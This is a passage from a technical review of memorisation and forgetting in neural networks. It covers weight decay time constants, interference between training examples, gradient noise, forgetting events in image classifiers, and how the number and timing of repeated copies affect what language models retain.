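Under Adam, nearly all of the neurons were in use when the network first fitted its training data, and many dropped out during the long delay before it generalised. Training used full batches, so every neuron received the same number of updates. A neuron stayed in use if its gradient was large relative to the weight decay acting on it.

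Sager and colleagues confirmed this by changing the two forces separately. Effective neurons made up 61% of the layer under ordinary Adam and 99% with equalised gradients. Adjusting only each neuron's decay also gave 99%. When they equalised the gradients but kept each neuron's original ratio of gradient to decay, the share was 57%. This is strong causal evidence about neurons, but it doesn't show that the neurons with larger gradients served more examples.

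Muon left between 47% and 61% of the layer effective, like six other optimisers that don't rescale each neuron separately, so it did not spread the computation out. How weight decay enters the update mattered more. In a 30-million-parameter language model, 24% of the feed-forward neurons went nearly unused when decay passed through Adam's rescaling, compared with 0.9% under AdamW.

These results make Pope's proposed deletion test harder to interpret. Sager and colleagues repeatedly removed the neuron whose loss did the most damage until accuracy fell below 50%, which took 23 neurons in the concentrated network and 61 in the spread-out one. Deletion could therefore become more harmful during training because of the optimiser and the weight decay, even if the number of examples each circuit serves stays the same.

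### What carries over from gradient descent

Circuits for common patterns usually still form first under Adam, but a ratio of formation times calculated for gradient descent, such as 100 to 1, can shrink to 10 to 1 or vanish, depending on the batch size and on how many steps Adam averages its gradient statistics over. With Muon, even the order is uncertain, because it depends on whether the circuits occupy separate directions in a weight matrix.

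The optimiser can affect retention by rescaling a circuit's signal, whatever opposes it, or both, which changes the balance between them. Different updates don't necessarily cause more forgetting. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) finds that Muon and AdamW change a model's weights in very different ways during further training, but neither causes systematically more forgetting. That comparison measured broad abilities, which many examples support, so it doesn't show whether the choice of optimiser affects how long a model keeps something it saw only once or twice.

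## What weakens a circuit between its updates?

Once formed, a memorising circuit stays in place unless something weakens it. Pope named three things that could: weight decay, interference from other examples, and gradient noise from random minibatches. They work at different speeds, and two of them fade once a network fits its training data. How often a circuit needs updates to survive therefore depends on the training set-up as well as on the circuit.

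### The time constant of weight decay

AdamW multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay setting. If a weight gets no gradient for n steps, the share of it that remains is

(1 − ηλ)ⁿ ≈ e^(−ηλn)

This share falls to 37% after 1/(ηλ) steps, a period called the time constant, τ. *Straight to Zero* (2025) gives 0.1 as the typical λ for large language models. With η = 0.0003, τ is about 33,000 steps, and an unused weight halves about every 23,000 steps.

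Wang and Aitchison (2024) showed in *How to set AdamW's weight decay* that this rule makes each weight a moving average of its past updates. An update from n steps ago contributes e^(−n/τ) of its original size, so the current weights mostly reflect roughly the last τ steps. Older updates fade even if no later example pushes the weights the other way.

### A push every T steps

Suppose a weight gets a push of fixed size every T steps and only decays in between. Just before the next push, the latest one is T steps old and has shrunk to e^(−T/τ) of its size, the one before it to e^(−2T/τ), and so on. In units of one push, these add up to

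1 / (e^(T/τ) − 1)

The table gives the results for τ = 33,000 steps, once the weight has settled into a regular cycle.

| Gap between pushes | Just after a push | Just before the next | Average over the cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,300 steps (τ/10) | 10.5 | 9.5 | 10 |
| 33,000 steps (τ) | 1.58 | 0.58 | 1 |
| 330,000 steps (10τ) | 1.00 | 0.00005 | 0.1 |

When the gaps between pushes are short, the weight builds up to many times the size of a single push and barely dips between pushes. When the gaps are long, each push disappears before the next arrives, so whether any weight remains at the end of training depends on when the last push came. The average weight is always τ/T, which is proportional to the frequency of pushes. Only the low point of the cycle has something like a threshold, at gaps of around one time constant.

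When training repeats the same data, each example appears once per epoch, so T is the length of an epoch. Wang and Aitchison found that the best time constant, measured in epochs, stayed roughly the same when they enlarged the dataset, for both image classifiers and a small language model. Developers who keep this time constant fixed in epochs weaken the decay as the dataset grows, so a memorising circuit loses about the same share of its weights between exposures.

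The model leaves out several things that matter in real training. One is that pushes vary in size, because a weight that has decayed leaves more residual error and so gets a stronger push. Suppose plain gradient descent pulls a weight towards its best value w* with a strength h times the remaining distance, while decay pulls it towards zero with strength λ. The two balance at

w = w* × h / (h + λ)

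Gao and colleagues derived the same balance, with the frequency of a pattern in place of h. When the loss is an average over the whole dataset, h grows with the number of examples that use the weight (its support), so support decides how much of the weight survives. Xu (2026) proposes a similar criterion for whole circuits in *Spectral Edge Dynamics*, but labels it a heuristic. Under this criterion, decay eliminates a circuit if h is below the decay strength.

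Decay also slows as the learning rate falls during training. Over 100,000 steps at a constant learning rate of 0.0003, an unused weight shrinks to 5% of its size. If the learning rate instead falls steadily from 0.0003 to zero, 22% remains. Depth speeds up the loss, because a circuit whose effect is the product of two weights loses strength twice as fast as either weight alone.

The size of a circuit's weights isn't always the right measure of its strength. Many networks rescale the signals between layers, and Wang and Aitchison analysed an idealised case in which multiplying all the weights by the same positive number leaves every output unchanged. Shrinking all the weights equally therefore doesn't change what such a network outputs, so decay can weaken a circuit only relative to others that keep getting updates. Decay also favours circuits that need less weight to produce the same confidence,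 which is a rival explanation for why general circuits win.

### Weights that never get an update

Rare tokens in a language model's vocabulary provide a natural experiment on decay. Each token has an input embedding, a row of weights that the model uses only when that token appears in the input. Some tokens almost never appear in the training text, because developers often build the vocabulary from different data. In models that keep input and output embeddings separate, the input embeddings of those tokens almost never get a gradient.

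*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) compared the embeddings of unseen tokens across openly released models. These embeddings had shrunk nearly to zero in OLMo v1.7, which applies weight decay to embeddings. They had not shrunk this way in OLMo v1, which uses no weight decay, or in Pythia, whose training code applied decay only to weights the model had just used. The models differ in other ways, but the pattern is what we would expect from their decay rules, and it shows that a lack of updates doesn't by itself shrink a weight.

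These rows never stored anything useful, so what happened to them is not direct evidence about learned circuits. However, in OLMo v1.7, embeddings were also larger for tokens that appeared more often, across the full range from unseen tokens to the most common ones.

That relation may not hold everywhere. Finke (2025), in *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, found about 936 tokens with very small embeddings in an open model from OpenAI and attributed the small embeddings to weight decay. This explanation assumes that OpenAI applied weight decay to embeddings. But some of the largest embeddings belonged to odd strings, such as Chinese spam phrases, that were probably rare in the training text.

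### Which training data the final model retains

Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, measured retention over whole training runs. They computed a finished language model's loss on each of its training batches, in the original order. All the batches came from the same mixture of text, so the loss curve would be flat if the model retained everything equally.

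The finished models did about as well on early batches as on text they had never seen, and they did best on batches from somewhere in the later part of training. Across about 600 such curves of performance across batches, for models of 111 million to 3.9 billion parameters, the shape depended mainly on τ as a share of the run. Changing the learning rate, the decay setting or the batch size barely changed the curve if τ stayed the same. A longer τ moved the best-retained batches earlier. Large changes to the memory of Adam's own running averages made little difference.

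Models did not always retain the latest data best. In one set of runs, the learning rate dropped to 1% of its peak after 70% of the steps, and the final model did best on text from before the drop. Text seen after the drop had changed the weights much less. To test whether this mattered in practice, Bergsma and colleagues trained ten models, placing the same code-heavy text in a different tenth of each run. The models did best on new code when that text fell where the curve was lowest.

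They offer the same explanation for a puzzling result from Meta. Adding school maths problems at the end of training improved the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 but not the 405-billion one. In the larger model, this last phase covered only about three steps, at a learning rate already close to zero. By their explanation, the phase barely changed the weights, so there was little for the model to retain even though the exposure was recent.

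Decay could not explain all of the forgetting. The models retained early batches less well than the share of each update remaining in the final weights would predict. Bergsma and colleagues attribute the difference to what they call minimizer drift, in which later changes to the rest of the network stop an update from helping with its batch, even though the update is still in the weights.

Two of the 3.9-billion-parameter runs support this. They used the same data, learning rate, weight decay and batch size, so decay left the same share of each update in both. But one started from random weights and the other from a trained model, and their retention curves differed. A circuit can therefore lose its effect even if decay has hardly shrunk its weights.

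### How other examples do damage

Researchers have studied catastrophic forgetting since the 1980s, usually by training a network on one task and then on another, with no further examples of the first. Ordinary training mixes the examples, but something similar happens between two exposures to the same example, when the network trains only on others.

The size of the damage follows from the update rule. A step for example j changes each weight by η × rⱼ × aⱼ, where rⱼ is its residual error and aⱼ is how strongly that weight affects its margin. The same step changes the margin of another example, i, by approximately

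η × rⱼ × (sum of aᵢaⱼ over all the weights)

If the two examples share no weights, the sum is zero and the step for j does no harm to i. If they pull their shared weights in the same direction, the sum is positive and the step also strengthens i. The step can weaken i only if they pull shared weights in opposite directions.

This complicates Pope's count of the examples that could degrade a circuit. In a training set of 10,000, 9,999 other examples could degrade a circuit that stores one answer, but how much damage they can do depends on the network's remaining error on them. If the network already predicts all of them at 99.9%, their combined push is at most about as large as that of ten examples it gets completely wrong. Interference therefore fades as a network fits a fixed training set, but it continues in a language model that reads new text at every step, because new text always leaves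 some error.

Large support makes strengthening updates more frequent, and the formula suggests that it also leaves fewer examples that weaken the circuit, because other examples that use a general circuit mostly strengthen it.

*Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) reports behavior close to that of the model with a push every T steps. The researchers trained a small language model on children's stories and repeated one sequence every 40 steps. The loss on that sequence fell at each exposure and rose in between, as it does for passages that researchers insert into a model's training data. With a time constant of 33,000 steps, decay would remove only about 0.1% of a weight in 40 steps, so interference is a much more likely cause of such fast swings.

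They then reserved 30% of the neurons in the model's feed-forward layers as "memorization sinks". Each sequence always used the same subset of sinks while the rest stayed switched off, so most other sequences could change only some of the neurons it relied on. The swings became smaller and the loss on the repeated sequence stayed lower. That sequence still appeared only every 40 steps, so protection from other examples improved retention without more frequent exposure. The protection was partial, and switching off most of the sinks for each sequence may have had other effects.

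When Ghosal and colleagues trained a model on a larger set of repeated stories, its performance on those stories with the sinks removed also got worse late in training. The neurons shared by all sequences had apparently memorised some of the content early on and then lost it. A likely reason is gradient starvation: the sinks kept the residual error low, so the shared neurons received little corrective gradient while updates from other sequences kept changing them.

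### Ten later facts

If interference causes forgetting, changing only the later training should change how much a model keeps. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, using Qwen3-4B, an open language model, and invented facts such as a metal that melts when it gets cold.

The model trained on one fact, then on ten others in a fixed order, and then answered new questions about the first. The training data was either "repeated statements", which gave the same sentence over and over in two formats, or "varied examples", which gave 24 different restatements, questions and consequences. The experiment was run three times for each of 24 original facts. The table shows how often the model still answered correctly.

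| Training for the original fact | Ten later facts as repeated statements | Ten later facts as varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Using varied examples for the later facts raised retention by 37.6 percentage points on average. Changing how the model learned the original fact made no clear difference (−2.4 points, 95% interval −9.2 to 4.1).

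Weight decay can't account for this forgetting. For each fact, O'Neill and colleagues trained a small set of extra weights, merged them into the model and froze the result before starting on the next fact. Decay could shrink only the extra weights being trained at the time. The weights that stored the original fact were still there, but the model could no longer use them because of the weights added for later facts.

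The reason varied examples did less damage is less clear. They moved the weights less than the same number of steps on one repeated sentence, which may explain why the model retained more. Either way, what the model learned later mattered more than how it had learned the original fact. The experiment did not vary how often the original fact appeared, so it can't show how much extra exposures would have helped.

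Interference may also hide a circuit without destroying it. After a longer sequence of 20 facts taught as repeated statements, the model answered only 1% of questions about earlier facts correctly. O'Neill and colleagues found that when the model failed every question about a fact, the sentence stating that fact still kept a median of 69% of the log-probability gain from its original training. About 69% of the wrong answers contained material from a fact the model had learned later.

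The old facts had left a trace, but newer ones dominated the answers. O'Neill and colleagues caution that this finding rests on the probability of a single sentence per fact, and that they did not show that the model could recover the lost answers. Even so, a wrong answer does not prove that the circuit for the right one is gone.

A penalty that made successive updates act on more distinct input patterns did not clearly help. The score on the harder questions was 46.7% with the penalty and 44.4% without it. The patterns barely overlapped even without the penalty, which may be why reducing the overlap further changed so little.

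### Gradient noise

Each minibatch gives only an estimate of the gradient over the whole training set, and the error in that estimate differs from step to step. This noise averages out to zero, but it can still shrink a weight if the size of the noise is proportional to the weight.

Suppose each step multiplies a weight by either 1.1 or 0.9, with equal probability. The average of the two factors is 1, but one rise and one fall together leave 99% of the weight. After 500 of each, only 0.7% remains. To keep the weight at its original size, a steady gradient would have to increase it by about 0.5% per step.

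*Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) showed that in most common network designs, a neuron whose incoming and outgoing weights are all zero gets no gradient from any example, so SGD can never move those weights away from zero. When the weights are close to zero, the gradient and its noise are both small, and the noise tends to push the weights the rest of the way to zero.

They worked out that a simple two-layer network loses a pattern if the pattern's strength in the data is below ηζ²/2, where η is the learning rate and ζ measures the noise. Doubling the learning rate therefore doubles the threshold. Strength is averaged over the dataset, so patterns that appear in few examples tend to be weak and should be lost first. In the simplest version, enough noise drives a weight to zero from any starting value, even though the loss at zero is higher than at nearby values. Noise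 can therefore eliminate an existing circuit as well as prevent one from forming.

The evidence from larger networks is mixed. Chen and colleagues trained two image classifiers and counted the neurons that were neither close to zero nor near-copies of another neuron. Higher learning rates usually left fewer of these neurons, and so did training longer at a high learning rate. Changing the batch size gave no simple pattern, although smaller batches should have had a similar effect because they make the gradient noisier. Many of the lost neurons had become near-copies of others, so the network may still carry out the same computation. The researchers did not measure how many examples each neuron had served.

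Minibatch noise can't be essential to the loss of circuits, because Sager and colleagues saw neurons drop out in full-batch training, which has no such noise. The noise also depends on residual error, because when a network fits every example almost perfectly, each example's gradient is close to zero, and so are the differences between minibatch gradients.

### When nothing erodes a circuit

When a network is trained without weight decay on a fixed dataset, interference and noise can also become weak. Once the network fits every example with high confidence, no example has much residual error, so there is little of either. Its memorising circuits then get almost no updates, yet they persist. The frequency hypothesis predicts their loss only if something weakens them faster than their own examples can restore them.

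The same number of updates can be more than enough in one network and too few in another, depending on how quickly the circuit weakens between them. If a circuit gets one update every 1,000 steps, weight decay with a time constant of 33,000 steps removes only about 3% of its strength between updates. By contrast, Ghosal and colleagues saw substantial forgetting within 40 steps.

Pythia's embeddings are an extreme case. If a token appears only once in training, its input embedding changes at around that step and then stays the same, because neither weight decay nor other examples act on it. But the layers that use the embedding keep changing, so by the end of training it may no longer have the same effect.

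## Do image classifiers forget the examples that have least in common with others?

An image classifier usually sees each training image once per epoch, so how often each image appears can't explain why it would keep some images and repeatedly forget others. The difference could come from updates on similar images. An update on one photo of a truck can strengthen circuits that other trucks also need, so a typical truck benefits from many updates and an odd-looking one mostly from its own. The frequency hypothesis therefore predicts that a network will forget the images that have least in common with the rest.

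Help from similar images may not be the only cause. An image could be easy to forget because its patterns appear rarely in training or because they recover less at each appearance, two factors that Gao and colleagues distinguish.

### Counting forgetting events

Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting During Deep Neural Network Learning*, counted how often a network went from classifying a training image correctly to getting it wrong. Checking every image after every update would have taken too long, so they checked an image only when it came up in a minibatch, before updating the weights. If the network had been right the last time the image came up and was now wrong, they added one to the image's count.

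Because the check comes before the update, it measures what the network retains about an image after about an epoch of training on others. The count is a lower bound because it misses any lapse the network corrects before it next sees the image. The table shows how many images the network learned and then never forgot in any of five runs, and how many of the least-forgotten images the researchers could remove before training without hurting accuracy on new images.

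| Dataset | Never forgotten | Removable |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 91.7% | 80% |
| Permuted MNIST (the same digits with shuffled pixels) | 75.3% | 50% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photos in ten classes) | 31.3% | 30% |

Permuted MNIST applies one fixed shuffle of the pixels to every digit. Each class keeps the same number of images, and any two images differ in exactly as many pixels as before, but the network forgot more images than it did on the original MNIST. The network was convolutional, a design that detects local patterns such as strokes, and shuffling breaks those up. How much two images have in common therefore depends partly on what the network can detect.

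The removal results fit the idea of large support. If a general circuit serves thousands of images, it should form and last even when some are missing. Removing the same number of CIFAR-10 images at random quickly reduced accuracy.

Forgetting counts from runs with different random seeds had an average correlation of 89.2%, so they did not depend mainly on batch order. To estimate chance forgetting, Toneva and colleagues also shuffled each gradient and applied it to a copy of the network. The copy forgot no image more than twice. But this control is weaker than it looks, because a network that moves in random directions probably learns few images, and it can only forget images it has learned.

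In another test, they gave 20% of the CIFAR-10 images random labels. The network forgot the relabelled images most often, and none of them was in the never-forgotten group. It forgot the same images less often under their original labels. The pictures and the number of exposures stayed the same, so forgetting depends on how an image's label fits with the rest of the data.

When an image is given a random label, however, training on similar images no longer helps the classifier learn that label and also pushes it towards a different answer. When the researchers instead added heavy noise to the pixels of 20% of the images, the pattern of forgetting was similar. Noise hides what an image shares with others without making its label wrong, so losing the help of similar images may be enough to cause forgetting. But noisy images are also harder to recognise, which could explain the forgetting too.

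### Training on one set of images at a time

Toneva and colleagues came closest to measuring support in an experiment where the network went long stretches without seeing an image while it trained on others. They divided 10,000 CIFAR-10 images into two sets of 5,000 and trained a network on one set at a time, switching every 20 epochs and tracking accuracy on both. When the division was random, the network forgot some of the images in the set it wasn't training on, even though both sets contained the same kinds of images.

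They then used forgetting counts from an earlier run to form two sets, one of 5,000 images that the network had never forgotten and one of 5,000 that it had forgotten at least once. While the network trained only on the forgettable images, its accuracy on the never-forgotten ones fell only slightly. While it trained only on the never-forgotten images, its accuracy on the forgettable ones fell sharply, and by more than with the random division. The pattern was the same whichever set came first.

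The absent images produced no updates during each 20-epoch block. The simplest explanation in terms of support is that never-forgotten images rely on general circuits, which training on the forgettable images also updates. The forgettable images seem to also need something that training on the never-forgotten images does not maintain.

But the researchers had chosen the sets by how easily the network forgot them, so some of the difference came from the selection itself. Accuracy can also differ after equal damage, because it depends only on whether each image's margin is above zero. If training on other images lowers every margin by 3, an image that started with a margin of 6 is still classified correctly, but one that started at 2 is not.

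One measurement suggests that small margins are not the whole explanation. Toneva and colleagues averaged each image's margin over the moments when the network had just forgotten it. The more often the network forgot an image, the more negative this average was (rank correlation −0.74). If the margins had only hovered around zero, the errors should have been small. But the average leaves out the moments when the network was right, so it doesn't show how large the margins were before the network forgot the images.

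### Measuring help from other images

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models*, measured how well a network can classify an image after training only on other images. They trained 2,000 networks at each of nine training-set sizes, from 10% to 90% of the available images. An image's consistency score is the average accuracy, on that image, of the networks that had not trained on it. A score near 1 means that networks can classify the image correctly even after training on a small sample of the others.

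The score measures support more directly than a forgetting count does, although it measures how other images affect the output, not how many of them train the same weights. On CIFAR-10, networks learned high-scoring images sooner, and the scores correlated strongly with forgetting counts. Learning speed differed less between high- and low-scoring images with Adam than with SGD, as we would expect if Adam reduces the advantage of shared gradients.

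Similarity between raw pixels was almost useless as a substitute for the consistency score, with a rank correlation between −0.10 and 0.15. Similarity inside a trained network worked better when it also took the labels into account.

An image can have a low consistency score because training on other images doesn't help the network classify it, or because it makes the network worse at classifying it. For some images, accuracy stayed below chance even when the network trained on 90% of the data, because training on the other images led it to a different answer. In the earlier formula for interference, the sum is near zero for an image that shares nothing with the others and negative for these images.

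Toneva and colleagues found that the 36 most forgotten images in CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, all appeared more than once in the training set under different labels. For example, one copy of a picture was labelled "girl" and another "baby". The updates for one copy undo those for the other, so the network forgets these images because their labels conflict, not because they are unusual.

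### Memorised images that the network keeps

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested a theory about why networks memorise at all. According to this long-tail theory, a dataset contains many rare kinds of example, some with only one representative. A network can't tell a useful rare example from a mislabelled one, so it has to memorise both to do as well as possible on new data. They defined the memorisation of an image as

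P(correct if the image is in the training set) − P(correct if it is left out)

They estimated both probabilities by training thousands of networks on random 70% samples of each dataset. On CIFAR-100, 18,099 of the 50,000 training images scored above 0.25, so including such an image made the network more than 25 percentage points more likely to classify it correctly.

These scores are for fully trained networks, which had kept the answers to thousands of images despite limited support from other images. A memorised answer can therefore survive with little support as long as the image keeps appearing in training. The experiment doesn't show how long the answers would last if the images stopped appearing.

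Some of these memorised training images helped the model classify new images. Feldman and Zhang found 888 CIFAR-100 test images that depended strongly on at least one memorised training image, and 774 of them depended on exactly one. Removing those training images lowered accuracy on the 888 test images from 72.1% to 45.4%. A circuit that serves a single training example can therefore help with unseen data.

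They also retrained only a network's last layer on each sample, keeping the earlier layers fixed after training them on the full dataset. Only 38 images scored above 0.25. The earlier layers had already made the memorised images look like others in their class, so most of the memorisation seems to be in those layers. This is another reason to look beyond the last layer when measuring a circuit's support.

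*Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* (2026) finds that transformer-based image classifiers also have a small group of highly memorised images. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) finds no correlation between Feldman and Zhang's memorisation scores and how accurately a network predicts arbitrary labels attached to its training images. It argues that the scores measure generalisation instead. If so, a network may have a circuit that memorises an image even when the image's score is zero, because other circuits would give the right answer anyway.

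The evidence is inconsistent on whether networks forget memorised images more often. *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite, 2021) reported that memorisation scores did not correlate with forgetting counts on CIFAR-100. This seems to conflict with the results of Jiang and colleagues, since the consistency score is roughly one minus the memorisation score.

The choice of images may explain the conflict. Paul and colleagues had memorisation scores for only 1,015 images, which is also the number of strongly linked training and test pairs that Feldman and Zhang selected from CIFAR-100. If the scores came from those pairs, the comparison included only images with memorisation scores above 0.25, which would make a correlation harder to detect. Jiang and colleagues' results covered the full range of images, so they are probably the better guide.

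Paul and colleagues also showed that difficulty early in training predicts later forgetting. After 20 epochs, they measured how far the network's predicted probabilities were from the right answer, which is residual error extended to several classes. These errors, averaged over ten networks, correlated with forgetting counts at epoch 200. Training on only the half of CIFAR-10 with the largest errors gave about the same accuracy as training on all of it. They withdrew a separate result about scores computed before training because a software bug had caused it. The correlation would appear whether the forgettable images lacked support or were simply hard.

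### Rare, complex and mislabelled images

In *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) trained a network on half of a dataset until it classified every image in that half correctly, then continued training on only the other half. For each image from the first half, they recorded the epoch after which the network never classified it correctly again. The network forgot mislabelled images quickly and rare ones slowly, and it rarely forgot images that were merely complex.

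They tested the effect of complexity by combining MNIST digits with CIFAR-10 photos. Many photos took as long to learn as mislabelled images, but the network mostly kept them once it had learned them. This is evidence against the idea that networks generally forget images because the images are hard to learn.

Maini and colleagues' test of rarity is the most direct test of support among these studies. CIFAR-100 groups its classes into 20 broad categories of five classes each. They trained a network to predict only the category, and gave the five classes in each category 500, 250, 125, 64 and 32 images. They repeated this with 20 random assignments of sizes to classes, so that size would not coincide with difficulty. The network learned the larger classes sooner, but class size had a very low correlation with how soon it forgot an image.

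This supports the frequency hypothesis for circuit formation and counts against it for retention. But the second half of the data contained all the same classes, with about 250 images of the largest and 16 of the smallest. Sixteen similar images per epoch may be enough to maintain a circuit, and the other 234 would then make little difference. Larger classes in the same category may also have helped the smaller ones. The experiment therefore can't show what happens to a circuit that serves only one or two images.

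Maini and colleagues used a simplified linear model to explain why networks quickly forget mislabelled images. A mislabelled image looks like the correctly labelled images in its group, so later updates on that group push its prediction away from the memorised wrong label. A rare image has almost nothing in common with later images, so training on them has little effect on its prediction, and the network forgets it only through slow, random drift. In this model, having little in common with other examples protects an image for a while.

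Work on removing training data from finished networks supports the same conclusion. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) analyses retraining a network on random labels for the images it is meant to forget. In its theory, this harms performance on other images most when they are close to the relabelled ones in the network's internal representation.

Forgetting counts measure retention imperfectly. Maini and colleagues tried using them to find mislabelled images, and scored how often a mislabelled image had a higher count than a correctly labelled one. Guessing would score 0.5. The counts scored 0.58 on CIFAR-10 and 0.30 on CIFAR-100, while the time of forgetting in the second half scored 0.94 and 0.87. Maini and colleagues suggest that networks learn mislabelled images so late that there is little time left to forget them. *Unified Regularity Measures for Sample-wise Learning and Generalization*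 (2021) makes a similar point, that very easy and very hard images both have few forgetting events.

This seems to contradict the earlier finding that relabelled images were forgotten most. The training schedule may explain the difference. Toneva and colleagues trained for 200 epochs, while Maini and colleagues stopped after at most 100, or sooner if the network had fitted all its training images.

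### A 2026 test on fine-tuned networks

The main forgetting studies above trained networks from scratch. In *Not All Forgetting Is Equal*, Daga and Ramu (2026) instead fine-tuned two pretrained classifiers, a convolutional network and a transformer, on retinal scans and on photos of 200 bird species. They checked every training image after every epoch.

Forgetting was less consistent than in the 2018 study. The rank correlation of forgetting counts between runs of the same network on the same images was only 0.37 to 0.56. Which images were easy to forget differed even more between the two networks, so forgetting depends on the network as well as the image.

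The number of images in a class did not predict how much of the class the networks forgot. The smallest class of retinal scans, with 19 training images, was the least forgotten. But this is weak evidence against the frequency hypothesis. Daga and Ramu sampled the retinal classes equally often, so an image from that class came up about 45 times as often as one from the largest class, which had 858 images. The bird dataset has 41 to 60 photos per species, which leaves little variation in class size to test.

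The most forgotten birds included the California gull and Forster's tern, which resemble other species in the dataset, while the networks never forgot distinctive birds such as the blue jay. This fits the idea that conflict with similar images causes forgetting, but Daga and Ramu did not measure how similar the species were.

Daga and Ramu also made some images up to 28 times as likely to be sampled as others, favouring those that the network tended to forget. No version improved accuracy on new images over uniform sampling, although with three runs per version they could have missed effects smaller than about four percentage points. An experiment like this could test whether extra exposures keep the network from forgetting vulnerable images, but they compared only accuracy on new images, not how well the network remembered the ones it saw more often.

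In Pope's account, memorising circuits wear away for good, but the networks forgot an image and never recovered it in fewer than 1% of cases. A forgotten image had a 47% to 70% chance of being classified correctly again at the next check. Such quick recovery suggests that much of the circuit was still there and that a small change had made the output wrong. None of these studies looked at the circuits themselves, so a forgetting event could mean that a circuit had decayed, that a competing one had outweighed it, or that its input from earlier layers had shifted.

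## How many repetitions does a language model need to memorise a passage and keep it?

Researchers can control how many times a model sees a passage by inserting copies of it into the training data, then test what the finished model remembers. The frequency hypothesis predicts that a model will retain passages with more copies better. If the raw number of updates decided retention, 64 copies would have about the same effect in a short training run as in a long one.

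### Three tests of memorisation

A model has memorised a passage verbatim if it can reproduce it word for word. The strictest test is extraction, in which researchers prompt the model with the start of the passage and check whether its continuation matches the original exactly. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) gives the usual lengths as 50 tokens for the prompt and 50 for the continuation.

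A forced-choice test checks which of two versions of a text, such as the original and a paraphrase, is more probable under the model. A likelihood test compares the model's loss on the passage with its loss on similar passages that were not in its training data. Likelihood tests can reveal memorisation that is too weak for extraction.

### Duplicates in ordinary training data

Early studies relied on passages that happened to appear more than once in the training data. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues, 2025) summarises two of the main results. Carlini and colleagues (2023) found that the probability of memorisation rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of copies, so going from 10 copies to 100 adds about as much as going from 1 to 10. Kandpal and colleagues (2022) showed that removing duplicates from the training data makes extraction attacks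 less successful.

The survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023) cites several studies in which models memorised text that had few or no duplicates, so duplication is not the only cause of memorisation.

Natural duplicates also make it hard to separate the effect of frequency from that of simplicity, because text that appears hundreds of times is often formulaic. Arnold (2025), in *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension*, found the same logarithmic rise in GPT-Neo models of 0.1 to 6 billion parameters and estimated how complex each passage was. Among passages with fewer than 10 copies, the models memorised simple ones more often. Above 100 copies, complexity made almost no difference.

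### The same copies in a larger corpus

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, avoided this problem by choosing the number of copies at random. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text. They inserted book passages, biographies, exam questions and other material into this text, each item 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, and removed web documents that matched the inserted texts so that the counts would be accurate.

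The table shows how often a model trained on 500 billion tokens had a lower loss on a book passage it had seen than on one it had not. Guessing would score 50%.

| Copies | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 54% |
| 4 | 50% | 56% |
| 16 | 55% | 73% |
| 64 | 73% | 99.6% |
| 256 | 99.9% | 100% |

The smaller model needed four times as many copies as the larger one to reach 73%. The number of copies needed also depends on how memorisation is measured. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, four copies of a Wikipedia passage were enough to measurably lower the loss on that passage, but exact reproduction became more common only at 16 copies.

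For passages repeated the same number of times, the 8-billion-parameter model memorised less on nearly every test when it trained on 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion. A passage with 256 copies contributed directly to 256 updates in both runs, so the number of updates does not determine how much a model retains.

Wei and colleagues' comparison can't establish their conclusion that memorisation depends on a text's frequency relative to the size of the corpus, because three things changed together. In the larger corpus, each passage's share of the data fell to a fifth of what it had been. For a passage repeated 256 times, the average gap between copies grew from about 190 steps to about 930. The model also trained about five times as long after the last copy, which gave interference and weight decay more time to act. To separate these causes, researchers would need to change one at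 a time, for example by keeping the copies 190 steps apart and only lengthening the training that follows.

Text that a model sees only once shows a similar pattern. When Bergsma and colleagues trained models on more tokens per parameter, the finished models had a smaller advantage even on their best-retained training batches. The Hubble result contrasts with a 2025 finding by Souly and colleagues that roughly the same number of poisoned documents was enough to compromise models of different sizes.

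### Copies early or late in training

Wei and colleagues also trained six 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, with all the copies of the texts in one half or one quarter of the run. When the copies came only in the first quarter, the final model had not memorised the texts. When they came only in the last quarter, it memorised more than a model trained with the same copies spread over the whole run.

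The first-quarter model had learned the texts and then forgotten them. Wei and colleagues tested saved checkpoints on Wikipedia passages and paraphrases with 256 copies each. In all four quarter-length runs, memorisation rose while the model was training on the copies, peaked once it had trained on all of them, and then declined.

This is some of the clearest evidence that a model can lose a memorised passage when the updates on that passage stop. The first-quarter and last-quarter runs had the same number of copies, the same average spacing and the same share of the corpus, so none of these can explain the difference. The comparison with evenly spread copies is harder to interpret, because putting all the copies in a quarter of the run also put them four times closer together.

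Weight decay probably wasn't the main cause of the forgetting. With Hubble's settings and AdamW's decay rule, about half of an update made at the end of the first quarter of training would still be in the weights when training ended. Unless that halving was enough to disable the circuits, updates from other text must have caused much of the forgetting.

### Does the learning rate explain the timing effect?

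The learning rate also changed during these runs, rising to 0.0004 over the first 5% of steps and then falling smoothly to 0.00004. Its average in the last quarter was about a sixth of its average in the first quarter, so the timing runs can't separate the effect of recent exposure from that of the learning rate.

The lower learning rate could help or hurt retention of the late passages. Each late copy changes the weights less, which should weaken memorisation, but later updates from other text are also smaller, so they should do less damage. Copies of the first-quarter passages changed the weights more, but the model then trained on other text while the rate was still high.

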